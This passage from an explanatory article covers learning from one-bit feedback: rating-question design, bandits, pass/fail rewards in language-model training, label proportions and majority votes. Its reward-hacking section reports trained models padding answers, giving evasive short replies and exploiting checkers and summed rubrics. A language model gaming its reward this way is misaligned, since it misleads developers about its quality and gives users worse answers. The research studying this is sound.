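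At 49%, the platform quickly identifies the worst item but takes a very long time to find the best. At 30%, it still separates the top two more slowly, because a share near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 10%, so the top pair needs a wider gap. The two rates are equal at about 28%, and a platform that used 30% would need roughly 27% more ratings to make mistakes as rare.

Trigonometry gives a shortcut when all items receive the same number of ratings. If each share is written as the squared sine of an angle, the bracket in the formula is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, so the best shares are evenly spaced in angle. For five items whose shares can range from 0% to 100%, the best shares are 0%, 15%, 50%, 85% and 100%.

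A real marketplace has thousands of workers, and some are so similar that the rate at which ratings separate them is practically zero. Garg and Johari therefore sort workers into a fixed number of quality groups and choose each group's share of positive ratings so that the platform separates every pair of neighbouring groups equally fast. Workers who get more jobs collect more ratings, so the shares for their groups can be closer together.

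The best question also depends on whether the platform mainly wants to find the best sellers or the worst. To find the worst, the question should be lenient enough that every seller in the top half gets at least 80% thumbs up, which leaves most of the range for telling the bottom half apart. A lenient question like the one on the home-repair platform may therefore be a sensible way to find bad contractors, but it is a poor way to find the best ones.

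### Trying out questions on Mechanical Turk

To use this theory, a platform has to know how people answer different questions. Garg and Johari showed 200 workers on Mechanical Turk ten short paragraphs of English, adapted from sample essays for a language test. Experts had scored the essays at five levels, with two paragraphs at each. For each paragraph, the workers chose one of six adjectives, drawn from a list of ten that ran from "abysmal" to "phenomenal". The researchers counted each choice as a yes to that adjective and every worse one, and as a no to every better one. From this they calculated, for example, the share of people who would call each paragraph "good" or better.

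No single question produced the ideal β, so the researchers looked for a mixture of questions. The platform picks a question at random for each customer, and the chance of a thumbs up is the average over the questions. For a platform that wants equal accuracy across the whole ranking, the best mixture mostly used the question of whether an item was "fair" or better. For one that mainly wants to rank the best items accurately, the best mixture used the question about "good" more often. In the experiment, none of the questions could separate two levels of bad writing that the experts had scored differently.

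The researchers then simulated a market with 500 items, using the answers from Mechanical Turk to predict how buyers would rate them. The chosen mixture of questions ranked the items more accurately than an equal mixture did, but less accurately than the ideal β would have. This is only partial evidence for the method because the rankings were simulated. The Mechanical Turk raters also had no reason to spare anyone's feelings, and a customer who knows that her "no" will cut a plumber's pay might answer differently.

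A stricter question could also bring back the racial gap. Suppose customers' opinions of white and non-white contractors still differ by 0.15 standard deviations, as the star ratings suggested. If half of white contractors' customers said yes to "Was the work excellent?", 44% of non-white contractors' customers would. That 6-point gap is larger than the gap in five-star ratings. The researchers' theory predicts a smaller gap, because a yes-or-no choice should make customers concentrate on the work. The home-repair data can't show which prediction is right, because almost everyone answered yes to the only binary question the platform asked.

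To get round the problem, DeCelles suggests in Rotman Insights Hub that platforms let customers add more detailed feedback that doesn't affect pay, and regularly check their ratings for differences between groups. The private answers on the freelance market suggest that such feedback would also be more candid, at least until the platform showed it to other customers.

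## Choosing actions from one-bit rewards

Garg and Johari's platform ranks workers by customer ratings. It also has to choose which worker to recommend for each job, and it then gets a rating for that worker only. If it always recommends the top-ranked worker, it may never find out that someone else is better, but spreading the jobs evenly gives many customers a worse worker than they could have had. This is a bandit problem, which means repeatedly choosing among options while seeing only the chosen option's reward.

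Suppose a chatbot company can answer questions in a brief or a detailed style, and each user's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1. With brief answers, half of the users have a satisfaction of 0.5 and half have 0.7, for an average of 0.6. With detailed answers, half have 0.4 and half have 1.0, for an average of 0.7. The company doesn't know these figures, and each brief answer it gives yields 0.1 less satisfaction on average than a detailed one would. The total of these losses is called regret. It equals the expected reward from always choosing the best option minus the expected reward from the company's actual choices.

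### The upper-confidence-bound rule

An upper-confidence-bound rule gives each option a score and chooses the option with the highest one. In a common version called UCB1, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 log *t* / *s*)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far, *s* is the number of times the company has tried the option, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for options that the company has rarely tried, because their averages are still uncertain. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds it has tried the brief style 200 times and the detailed style 800 times, with averages of 0.6 and 0.7. The scores are 0.86 and 0.83, so the rule chooses the brief style again, even though its average is lower.

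Each try shrinks an option's bonus, so the rule returns to a worse option less and less often. According to *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020), it tries such an option about 2 log *n* / Δ² times over *n* rounds, where Δ is the gap between that option's average and the best option's. In a million rounds with a gap of 0.1, that is about 2,800 brief answers and a regret of 280. Alternating between the two styles would give a regret of 50,000.

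### Rounding at random

Now suppose the company can receive only one bit per answer. Stochastic rounding turns a number between 0 and 1 into a single bit, using the number as the probability that the bit is 1. A satisfaction of 0.7 becomes a 1 in 70% of cases and a 0 otherwise. The average doesn't change, so brief answers produce 60% ones and detailed answers produce 70%.

Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021) point out in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* that an upper-confidence-bound rule keeps the same kind of guarantee with these bits as with exact rewards. For *k* options, its regret over *n* rounds grows at most in proportion to √(*nk* log *n*). In the example, the long-run formula still gives about 2,800 brief answers in a million rounds.

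Rounding rewards to one bit hurts UCB1 so little partly because UCB1 makes poor use of exact rewards. Its bonus depends only on the number of tries and is large enough for the noisiest rewards possible between 0 and 1. Rounding raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.24 for brief answers and from 0.09 to 0.21 for detailed ones. The gap between the styles equals two standard errors after 40 tries of each with exact rewards, but only after 180 tries of each with rounded rewards. A rule that adapted to the noise could therefore explore less with exact rewards.

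Hanna and colleagues assume that the exact rewards have a variance of about 1/4. This is the largest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1, and only rewards that are always 0 or 1, each half the time, reach it. Under that assumption, rounding loses hardly any information.

Vial and colleagues remove even the added noise, but their method needs a separate observer for each option, such as a remote sensor. The observer remembers all the rewards from its option and sends one bit per try. These bits encode the running average of the rewards as a binary number. After the first try, the observer sends a one-bit version of the average, then two-bit versions, each spread over two tries, then three-bit versions, and so on.

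The observer can send a short number because the average is itself uncertain. After 1,000 tries, the observer sends eight bits at a time, which give the average to within 0.004. The sampling error of an average of 1,000 rewards can be as large as 0.016, so more bits would add little. Vial and colleagues prove that the ratio of regret with one-bit messages to regret with full rewards approaches at most 1 as the number of rounds grows. In their simulations with five options and 10,000 rounds, the two regrets were close throughout. The choice of rule mattered more than whether the rewards were sent in full, since KL-UCB, a sharper rule, had less regret with one-bit messages than UCB1 had with full rewards.

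This arrangement works for a sensor but not for a crowd of users, because each user knows only her own opinion and can't report a digit of everyone's average. Kipnis and Duchi's first setting, in which people pool their scores before sending any bits, has the same advantage and limitation.

### Rewards with a wide range

Stochastic rounding works badly when the possible range of rewards is much wider than their usual variation. Suppose rewards can range from −100 to 100, but each option's rewards have a standard deviation of only 1. A reward near 0 is then rounded to −100 or 100 with about equal probability. The variance rises from 1 to 10,000, and Hanna and colleagues' limit on regret becomes about 100 times as large. This factor grows in proportion to the range divided by the standard deviation.

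A method called QuBan avoids this by placing its rounding levels around the current estimate of the average reward. The levels are one standard deviation apart, and QuBan rounds each reward at random to one of the two nearest levels. It gives short codes to levels near the estimate and longer codes to distant ones. In the long run it uses an average of about 3.4 bits per reward, and its upper bound on regret is at most 1.5 times the bound for exact rewards. In simulations with 100 options, QuBan used about 3 bits per reward and had little or no extra regret, while one-bit rounding usually did much worse.

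Hanna and colleagues also prove that at least 2.2 bits per reward are necessary if the observers have no memory, regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and the rounding error on every reward must behave like noise with at most half the standard deviation of the rewards. For comparison, a five-star rating can carry at most 2.3 bits. The last condition guarantees that regret stays within the factor of 1.5, but a method could in principle achieve low regret without meeting it, so the proof doesn't rule out one-bit learning in general.

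### Thresholds that the learner can choose

A learner that can choose the question for each bit doesn't need rewards with a narrow range. In *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback*, Lau and Scarlett (2025) look for the option with the highest median, or other quantile, using only questions such as "Is the reward at most 50?" Like their method for a single average, this one uses a noisy version of bisection to narrow down each option's quantile. It drops an option once the highest plausible value for its quantile is below the lowest plausible value for another option's.

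Here too, the number of tries needed grows only with the logarithm of the range. Lau and Scarlett also prove a lower limit on the number of tries that holds even when the learner sees full rewards. In difficult cases, their one-bit method comes within logarithmic factors of this limit.

Maximizing a quantile is a different goal from maximizing an average. In the example, the brief style has the higher 25th percentile (0.5 against 0.4), and the detailed style has the higher 75th percentile (1.0 against 0.7). A company that cares most about its least satisfied users might choose the brief style.

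Finding the best average is harder because rare, extreme rewards can affect it. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* gives the example of a seller who learns from accepted and refused prices which of several groups of buyers values a product most on average. The method draws prices at random, mostly near a rough first estimate, and ignores differences in value beyond a cutoff. If the standard deviation is σ, a cutoff 5σ from the estimate keeps the resulting error below 0.1σ, but keeping it below 0.01σ requires a cutoff of 50σ. The method therefore starts with a low cutoff to eliminate clearly worse groups, then raises it to separate close ones.

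The paper proves that, in the worst case, one-bit answers increase the number of tries by a factor that grows with log(σ/Δ). Lau and Scarlett found the same kind of penalty for estimating a single average.

### What a thumb maximizes

People don't round stochastically when they rate answers. A user with a satisfaction of 0.7 doesn't press thumbs up with probability 0.7, and the company can't choose her threshold. Suppose everyone presses thumbs up when their satisfaction is at least 0.5, and all users approve of brief answers but only half approve of detailed ones. UCB1 then learns to give brief answers, even if detailed ones would satisfy users more on average, because it maximizes the approval rate.

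A threshold can reverse the ranking of two options in any set of ratings, as it did with school pass marks. A bandit algorithm also acts on the reversed ranking and stops collecting evidence about the lower-ranked option.

| What the company receives | Detailed answers in a million rounds | Regret in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact satisfaction | about 997,200 | about 280 |
| Stochastically rounded satisfaction | about 997,200 | about 280 |
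| Thumbs with a threshold of 0.5 | about 110 | about 100,000 |

The gap in approval is 0.5, five times the gap in satisfaction, so the algorithm quickly abandons the better style. The company's own records would look excellent because the regret measured in thumbs is only about 55.

Differences between users' thresholds could help, but they remove the bias only if they cover the whole range of opinions. Random thresholds spread evenly over the whole scale act as stochastic rounding. If users' thresholds were spread this way, regardless of how satisfied they were, the approval rates would be 60% for brief answers and 70% for detailed ones, and the algorithm would choose correctly. If the thresholds were spread only between 0.4 and 0.6, the rates would be 75% and 50%, and the algorithm would wrongly choose brief answers.

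### One verdict per answer

Developers also use one-bit rewards to train language models by reinforcement learning. In programming, for example, a checker often gives an answer a reward of 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. A model can write too many different answers for developers to track the average reward of each one, so training instead adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely.

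Suppose the model passes with probability *p* on some problem. A standard method compares each reward with the average reward, which is *p*. A passing answer gets a weight of 1 − *p*, and a failing one gets −*p*. Let *d*₊ be the average change in parameters that would make a passing answer more likely, and *d*₋ the same for a failing answer. A share *p* of the answers pass and a share 1 − *p* fail, so

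average update = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*d*₊ − *d*₋)

The update is largest when the model passes half of the time, and it shrinks towards zero when the model nearly always passes or fails. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is also the Fisher information of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating with logistic noise, so in both cases a predictable verdict provides little information.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, estimates the average reward for a problem by having the model write several answers to it. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if *k* of *G* answers pass, the size of the update is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. In a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 when four answers pass and 0.33 when one passes. It is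 zero when all eight pass or all eight fail, because every reward then equals the average.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the chance of such a group as *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ:

| Chance of passing | *p*(1 − *p*) | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 17% | 3% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 66% | 44% |
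| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 85% |

Groups with identical rewards are common in real training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of 16,882 training steps in a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% near the end, perhaps because the model had learned to solve the easier problems every time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups provided no signal at the worst point of training.

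Wrong verdicts weaken the signal further. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models learning speed as scaling with 1 minus the sum of two error rates: the share of good answers that the checker fails and the share of bad answers that it passes. If both rates are 10% and half of the model's answers are good, learning runs at 80% of its normal speed. If the rates add up to 100%, the verdicts are useless, and above that they train the model toward bad answers.

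### Giving partial credit

A graded reward can distinguish between answers that all fail. In an extreme case from *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers passed under a pass-or-fail reward. Some of the failing answers met about 90% of the medical criteria on a checklist but got the same zero as useless ones. If the passes had been spread evenly over the questions, 98% of the groups of six answers would have contributed nothing to training. With graded rewards based on the checklist, 62% of the answers received some credit.

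A more detailed reward doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, using either a pass-or-fail reward or partial credit for the share of tests passed. They kept everything else the same, including 16 answers per problem and 768 training steps. In their main experiment, which used GRPO, partial credit led to faster early progress but nearly identical final results. The model solved 40.6% of new problems on a single attempt after pass-or-fail training and 40.9% after partial-credit training. With 16 attempts per problem, pass-or-fail training did slightly better, at 57.6% against 55.6%. Partial credit also had no consistent advantage with two other base models or a second training method.

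Li and colleagues found that the partial credit was graded, since 78% of groups with differing rewards contained at least three distinct scores. But a higher score often didn't mean that a program was closer to being correct. One task was to compute, for every position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that used a slow, unsuitable method passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another used the right approach but contained a small error and failed more tests. Partial credit rewarded the first program and penalized the second, though the second was easier to fix.

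To see how common this was, the researchers took 392 problems for which a group contained no fully correct program. In 57% of them, training would have encouraged at least one program with a fundamentally wrong approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small repair. These effects largely cancelled out, and the measured change in the probability of a known correct solution after an update was close to zero. Partial credit gave the model a training signal where pass-or-fail rewards gave none, but much of that signal was misleading.

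The experiment also suited pass-or-fail rewards, because the researchers judged the trained models by whether their programs passed every test. The reward therefore used the same threshold as the evaluation and caused no bias. The same is true of an experiment in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained a small model to answer questions using tools. One version received credit only for exactly matching the correct answer, and the other received partial credit for overlapping words. They averaged 48.0% and 48.2% exact matches, respectively. Partial credit helped on factual questions, where an answer with most of the right words is usually close, but hurt on arithmetic and financial questions, where a single incorrect digit or sign makes the answer wrong.

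### Scores that are easier to exploit

A model can also learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared rewards meant to stop models from stating falsehoods. Their pass-or-fail reward was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between an answer and documents from the web. A graded alternative, VeriScore, was the share of an answer's claims that the documents supported. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

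| Training reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Quality of general answers (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Pass or fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both rewards made the model more accurate, but VeriScore also made its general answers much worse. Under VeriScore, the model learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to make broad statements that were hard to get wrong. Under the pass-or-fail reward, an answer earned no credit if it contained one false claim, so padding didn't help. On a test that asked for biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

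The two rewards differ in more than the number of levels. The pass-or-fail reward is based on contradictions, while VeriScore is based on support. The pass-or-fail reward also counts "I don't know" as a pass, which probably explains much of the drop in wrong short answers. Chen and colleagues therefore tried turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward, with a threshold of 0.5. This didn't prevent the loss of quality, so having two levels was not enough by itself. But when they used the checker behind the successful pass-or-fail reward to give marks from 0 to 10 instead, the model exploited the checker's preference for certain styles. This second result is better evidence against the graded version, because the checker was the same.

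The model could exploit the pass-or-fail reward too. When the researchers weakened the penalty for departing from its original behaviour, the model started giving short, uninformative answers, which contain few claims that could be false.

Many developers use checklists, or rubrics, for tasks without a single correct answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these yes-or-no verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with these checklists worked significantly better than training with a judge's overall ratings. However, because the verdicts are added together, a model can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones.

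*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, in medical advice, training a small model on summed checklists raised its score on the same kind of checklist from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which doctors wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria.

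Before any training, the researchers could see the incentive by editing answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping the same criteria, and giving an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Asking the judge to grade the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, so the loss came from rewarding each criterion separately, not from grading itself. Rewriting the groups and also cancelling a group's credit for a serious mistake gave scores of 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the checklists. Both scores were better than the ordinary sum's, but the first was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also depended on the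 subject. In creative writing and general dialogue, judges who saw no checklist preferred the model trained on summed checklists to the untrained one.

Even a score out of 100 leaves out much of what a judge knows. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to write short stories, with a stronger model standing in for a human expert. The expert wrote a critique of each story before scoring it. The researchers taught smaller models to imitate the expert, some from the critiques and scores and others from the scores alone, and used them as judges during training. The story writer learned to exploit the judge trained on scores alone much sooner than the one trained on both, and the scores-only judge's agreement with the expert fell rapidly. The scores were also less precise than the 100-point scale allowed, since the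 expert's repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

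## Approval shares reported for whole batches

In the previous sections, each thumb came with the answer it rated. Suppose instead that a chatbot company groups its answers into batches of 20 to protect users' privacy. Its developers can read all 20 answers in a batch, but they learn only that users approved of 70% of them, not which 14. They want a model that predicts whether users will approve of a single answer. Researchers call this problem learning from label proportions, where a label proportion is the share of positive labels in a batch.

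The problem is common in online advertising. People click an advert on a publisher's website but buy on the advertiser's, so linking a click to a purchase means tracking the user. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox that report purchases only in aggregate. Advertisers still need a prediction for each click to help them decide how much to bid in automated auctions. Election analysts have a similar problem, since they know each district's totals but not how each person voted.

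Research on the problem dates from the mid-2000s. In *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (2009), Quadrianto and colleagues combined the shares with the average features of each batch to estimate the average features of each class, which is enough to fit a simple logistic model. In *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* (2013), Yu and colleagues treated the missing labels as unknowns and looked for a classifier whose predictions fitted the reported shares. In 2014 they studied the more general rule of choosing the predictor that matches the most shares.

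### A substitute label for each answer

Write *k* for the batch size, α for the share of the batch that users approved of, and *p* for the overall approval rate. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, developed a method that amounts to giving every answer in the batch the same substitute label:

substitute label = *k*(α − *p*) + *p*

If users approve of 60% of answers overall and 70% of those in a batch of 20, each answer in that batch gets a label of 20 × (0.7 − 0.6) + 0.6 = 2.6. If they approve of only 50% of the batch, each answer gets a label of −1.4. Neither label is a valid probability, but the labels are right on average.

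The reason is that the number of thumbs up in a batch, *k*α, is the sum of one answer's own label *y* (1 or 0) and the labels of the other *k* − 1 answers. If the company forms batches at random, each of the others has an expected label of *p*, whatever the first answer is like. Subtracting (*k* − 1)*p* therefore removes their expected contribution:

*k*α − (*k* − 1)*p* = *y* + (the other labels' deviations from *p*)

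The left side is a rearrangement of the substitute label. The deviations average zero, so the substitute label equals the true label on average. The developers can estimate *p* by averaging the shares from all batches.

The deviations also add noise. Each has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the substitute label has a variance of *kp*(1 − *p*), *k* times that of a separate thumb.

Suppose half of the answers are detailed and half are brief, and the developers want to know how much the approval rates of the two styles differ. A random batch of 20 usually contains between 8 and 12 detailed answers, so they can check whether approval is higher in batches that contain more of them. With 10,000 thumbs in batches of 20 and approval rates near 60%, the estimated difference has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. If the thumbs were reported separately, the standard error would be 1.0 point with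 all 10,000 and 4.4 points with only 500. Each batch therefore gives about as much information about the difference as one separate thumb. The overall approval rate has a standard error of 0.5 points either way, because the average of the batch shares is the average of all the thumbs.

### Keeping the noise from growing

Training a model on substitute labels can lose more information than this. All the answers in a batch share a substitute label and therefore have nearly the same error, which doesn't average out within the batch. In the 2023 paper's guarantees, the number of thumbs needed for a given accuracy grows with *k*². Ignoring constant multipliers, 10,000 thumbs in batches of 20 would then provide only as much information as 25 separate ones.

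Applebaum and colleagues remove the extra factor of *k* by centring. A model's penalty for its prediction about an answer can always be written as *f*₁ + *y f*₂, where *f*₁ is the penalty if the user pressed thumbs down and *f*₂ is how much a thumbs up changes it. With substitute labels, the error in a batch's share gets multiplied by the sum of *f*₂ over the batch. The developers can calculate the average of *f*₂ over all answers without seeing any labels, so they can subtract it first:

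batch penalty = average of (*f*₁ + *p f*₂) over all answers + (α − *p*) × sum over the batch of (*f*₂ − average *f*₂)

The centred terms in a random batch of size *k* partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √*k*. Random variation in the share shrinks as 1/√*k*. The two effects offset each other, so the noise per batch no longer depends on *k*.

Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) had used a similar correction for squared error in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*. They tested it on about a million artificial examples. The variance of their estimated loss stayed close to 0.034 for most batch sizes and reached 0.055 for batches of 256, while the variance with two earlier methods rose in proportion to the batch size.

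They also proved that the number of thumbs has to grow in proportion to *k* in the hardest case, when two candidate models predict the same overall approval rate and differ only in which answers they predict users will like. If the models predict different overall rates, the total number of thumbs up helps to tell them apart, so batching requires fewer additional thumbs.

### Matching the shares

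A simpler method trains the model so that its average prediction for each batch is close to the reported share. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how this can go wrong in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*. In a chatbot version of their example, two-thirds of the answers are long, and users approve of half of those. The other third are short, and users approve of all of them, so the overall approval share is two-thirds. A model that predicts a thumbs up only for long answers matches that share but is wrong two-thirds of the time. A model that predicts a thumbs up only for short answers doesn't match the share but is wrong one-third of the time.

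But the first model predicts thumbs up for two-thirds of the answers, which matches the overall approval rate. In batches of 20, its average squared mismatch with the reported shares is 0.033, compared with 0.122 for the second model. Developers who choose the model with the smaller mismatch will therefore tend to pick the worse one, and collecting more batches makes that choice more certain, so this error is a bias. To correct it, they can multiply the mismatch by the batch size, *k*, then subtract *k* − 1 times the squared gap between the model's overall rate and the true one. The results are 0.67 and 0.33, the models' actual error rates.

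Neither model in the example can represent the true chances of approval, which are 50% for long answers and 100% for short ones. A flexible neural network often can, and Li and colleagues suggest this is why matching usually works well in practice.

### Tests on images and adverts

In 2023, Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested substitute labels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with batches of 2 to 1,024 images. With linear models, their method did about as well as the older method of Quadrianto and colleagues, which can't train neural networks as theirs can. Accuracy on new images tended to peak and then fall as training continued, probably because the networks were memorizing noisy labels.

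Li and colleagues compared the method with matching and with their corrected version of matching. The networks had to tell odd digits from even ones and animals from machines. These are the error rates on new images for the largest network:

| Batch size | Digits, substitute labels | Digits, corrected matching | Photos, substitute labels | Photos, corrected matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
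| 100 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 15.2% | 13.7% | 36.1% | 36.6% |

Plain matching did about as well as the corrected version. With batches of 1,000, the networks had only 60 shares to learn from for the digits and 50 for the photos. They learned little about the photos, where always guessing "animal" would be wrong 40% of the time.

An error below 1% from 600 shares probably overstates how much can be learned from batches of thumbs ratings. Whether a digit is odd doesn't depend on who labels it, so the labels contain almost no noise. The share for a batch of 20 can then carry about 3.2 bits if half of the labels are positive, compared with 1 bit for a single label. Users disagree about chatbot answers, so much of the variation in their shares would reflect who happened to rate each batch.

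The later papers added census records and simulated particle collisions. In Busa-Fekete and colleagues' 2025 tests, their method was the most accurate at every batch size from 1 to 512, especially after only a few passes through the data. With batches of 64, all the methods tested labelled more than 80% of the photos and more than 65% of the collisions correctly. Applebaum and colleagues instead measured the quality of the predicted probabilities. Plain matching did best with small batches, and their centred method did best with large ones on everything except the digits. They found the same pattern in click data from the advertising company Criteo, with batches of up to 2,048. Matching is less noisy than the centred method, but its bias grows with the batch size.

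### When the batches are not random

The substitute label is badly wrong if a batch contains similar answers. Suppose a batch consists of 20 answers to coding questions, with an approval rate of 80%, while the overall rate is 60%. The average substitute label is then 20 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 4.6, when it should be 0.8. The formula multiplies a real difference between groups by the batch size, and collecting more batches doesn't correct the error.

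Grouping similar answers can nevertheless be better than random batches if developers know the answers are grouped and use a different method. *Learning from Aggregated Data* (2023) shows that batching data points with common features need not lose any information. If all 20 answers in a batch have the same features, the model makes the same prediction for each, and the correction it needs depends only on the total number of thumbs up. A company that groups answers only by topic can learn how approval varies between topics, but it can learn little from the shares about whether users prefer short answers within a topic.

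Batches with a share near 0% or 100% are also informative, because they almost reveal the individual labels. Yu and colleagues (2014) used this to turn guarantees about shares into guarantees about single examples. The same property weakens privacy. If users approve of 95% of answers, 36% of random batches of 20 contain only thumbs up, and anyone who sees such a batch's share knows how every user in it voted.

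### Many ratings of one answer

A share can also come from many people rating the same answer. If 14 of 20 users approve of it, 70% is a graded label for that answer, with 21 possible levels. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*), where *m* is the number of raters and *p* is the share of all users who would approve. If *p* is 70%, the standard error is 20 points for 5 raters and 10 points for 20. Reducing it to 5 points takes 84 raters. As with the estimates of average opinion, the share reflects how strongly people approve only if raters differ.

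If the company needs to know about one particular answer, it has to ask many people about that answer. If it wants the chatbot's average approval rate, it should usually spread the ratings out. Suppose it collects *N* ratings in total, with *m* for each answer. Let τ² be the variance of the true approval rates between answers, and *v* the average of *p*(1 − *p*) within answers. With different people rating each answer, the variance of the estimated average is

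(*m*τ² + *v*) / *N*

For a fixed total number of ratings, the standard error is lowest when *m* is 1. For example, if the average approval rate is 70% and the rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, τ² is 0.04 and *v* is 0.17. A thousand ratings then give a standard error of 1.4 points with one rating per answer and 2.4 points with ten. With ten ratings per answer, the company would need 2.7 times as many ratings to bring the standard error down to 1.4 points.

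Having several people rate the same answer becomes worthwhile when new answers are expensive, for instance because a specialist has to write each question. If preparing an answer costs as much as *c* ratings, the best number of raters per answer is about √(*cv*)/τ. In the example, this is two raters when *c* is 1 and six or seven when *c* is 10.

In several experiments, one or two ratings per item were often best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* translated documents once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many twice. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), people judged explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to, and one or two raters per input gave the lowest expected error at most budgets. For training data, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends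 labelling many examples once when examples are cheap, provided the raters are good enough. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (Kadasi and Singh, 2023) found that models trained on several labels per example don't always do better than models trained on one or a few.

These comparisons can be too favourable to single ratings if they ignore raters' habits. A harsh rater is harsh about every answer, so that rater's errors don't cancel out across answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters are needed to reliably show that two systems differ. When the analysis tracked raters across items, the best number of raters per item, measured by average absolute error, rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

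The number of different raters also matters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves that, with a fixed group of raters, some error remains however many examples each rates. If people's personal approval rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average from the same ten people has a standard error of at least 4.7 points. When each answer gets only one rater, that rater should therefore be a different person for each answer where possible.

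### What a majority vote throws away

Many teams collect several ratings of an answer and keep only the majority verdict, so 11 approvals out of 21 and 21 out of 21 both become a thumbs up. This loses a larger share of the information the further the true approval rate is from 50%. With 21 raters, the verdict keeps 65% of the Fisher information about the approval rate if the true rate is 50%, but only 16% if it is 70%. At 90% it keeps almost none, because the majority is practically certain to approve.

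*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) calculates how keeping only the majority vote on each answer affects a model trained on many answers. A majority of *m* votes is informative only when the answer's approval rate is within roughly 1/√*m* of one half, and only roughly one answer in √*m* is that close. The variance of the trained model's parameters is therefore larger than it would be with all the votes, by a factor that grows with √*m*.

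Majority votes also change what the model learns to predict. If 70% of users approve of an answer, a majority of five raters will approve of it 84% of the time. A model trained on those verdicts learns to predict 84%, and more of the same data won't correct the prediction to 70%.

A majority vote makes more sense when a question has a correct answer and the raters sometimes get it wrong. If five people each have a 70% chance of judging a factual claim correctly, and they err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes this case from disagreement that reflects people's real opinions, which nobody should remove as noise. Even for factual claims, it is better to store the separate votes, because a team can calculate the majority from them later but can't recover the share from the majority verdict.

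## Reward models trained on binary and on graded comparisons

Developers train a reward model on human judgments, such as comparisons of two answers, to score a language model's answers. They then use the scores to train the language model itself. Developers often collect graded judgments but discard the grades. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators which of two answers was better and whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". As Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the comparisons at the other two.

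### The Bradley-Terry loss

Write *d* for the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the other answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of that choice is σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the penalty for the pair is

−log σ(*d*)

The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, and 5.01 if it scores it 5 points lower. The gradient that pushes the two scores apart has size 1 − σ(*d*), where *d* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This is 0.27 when the chosen answer is 1 point ahead and 0.05 when it is 3 points ahead.

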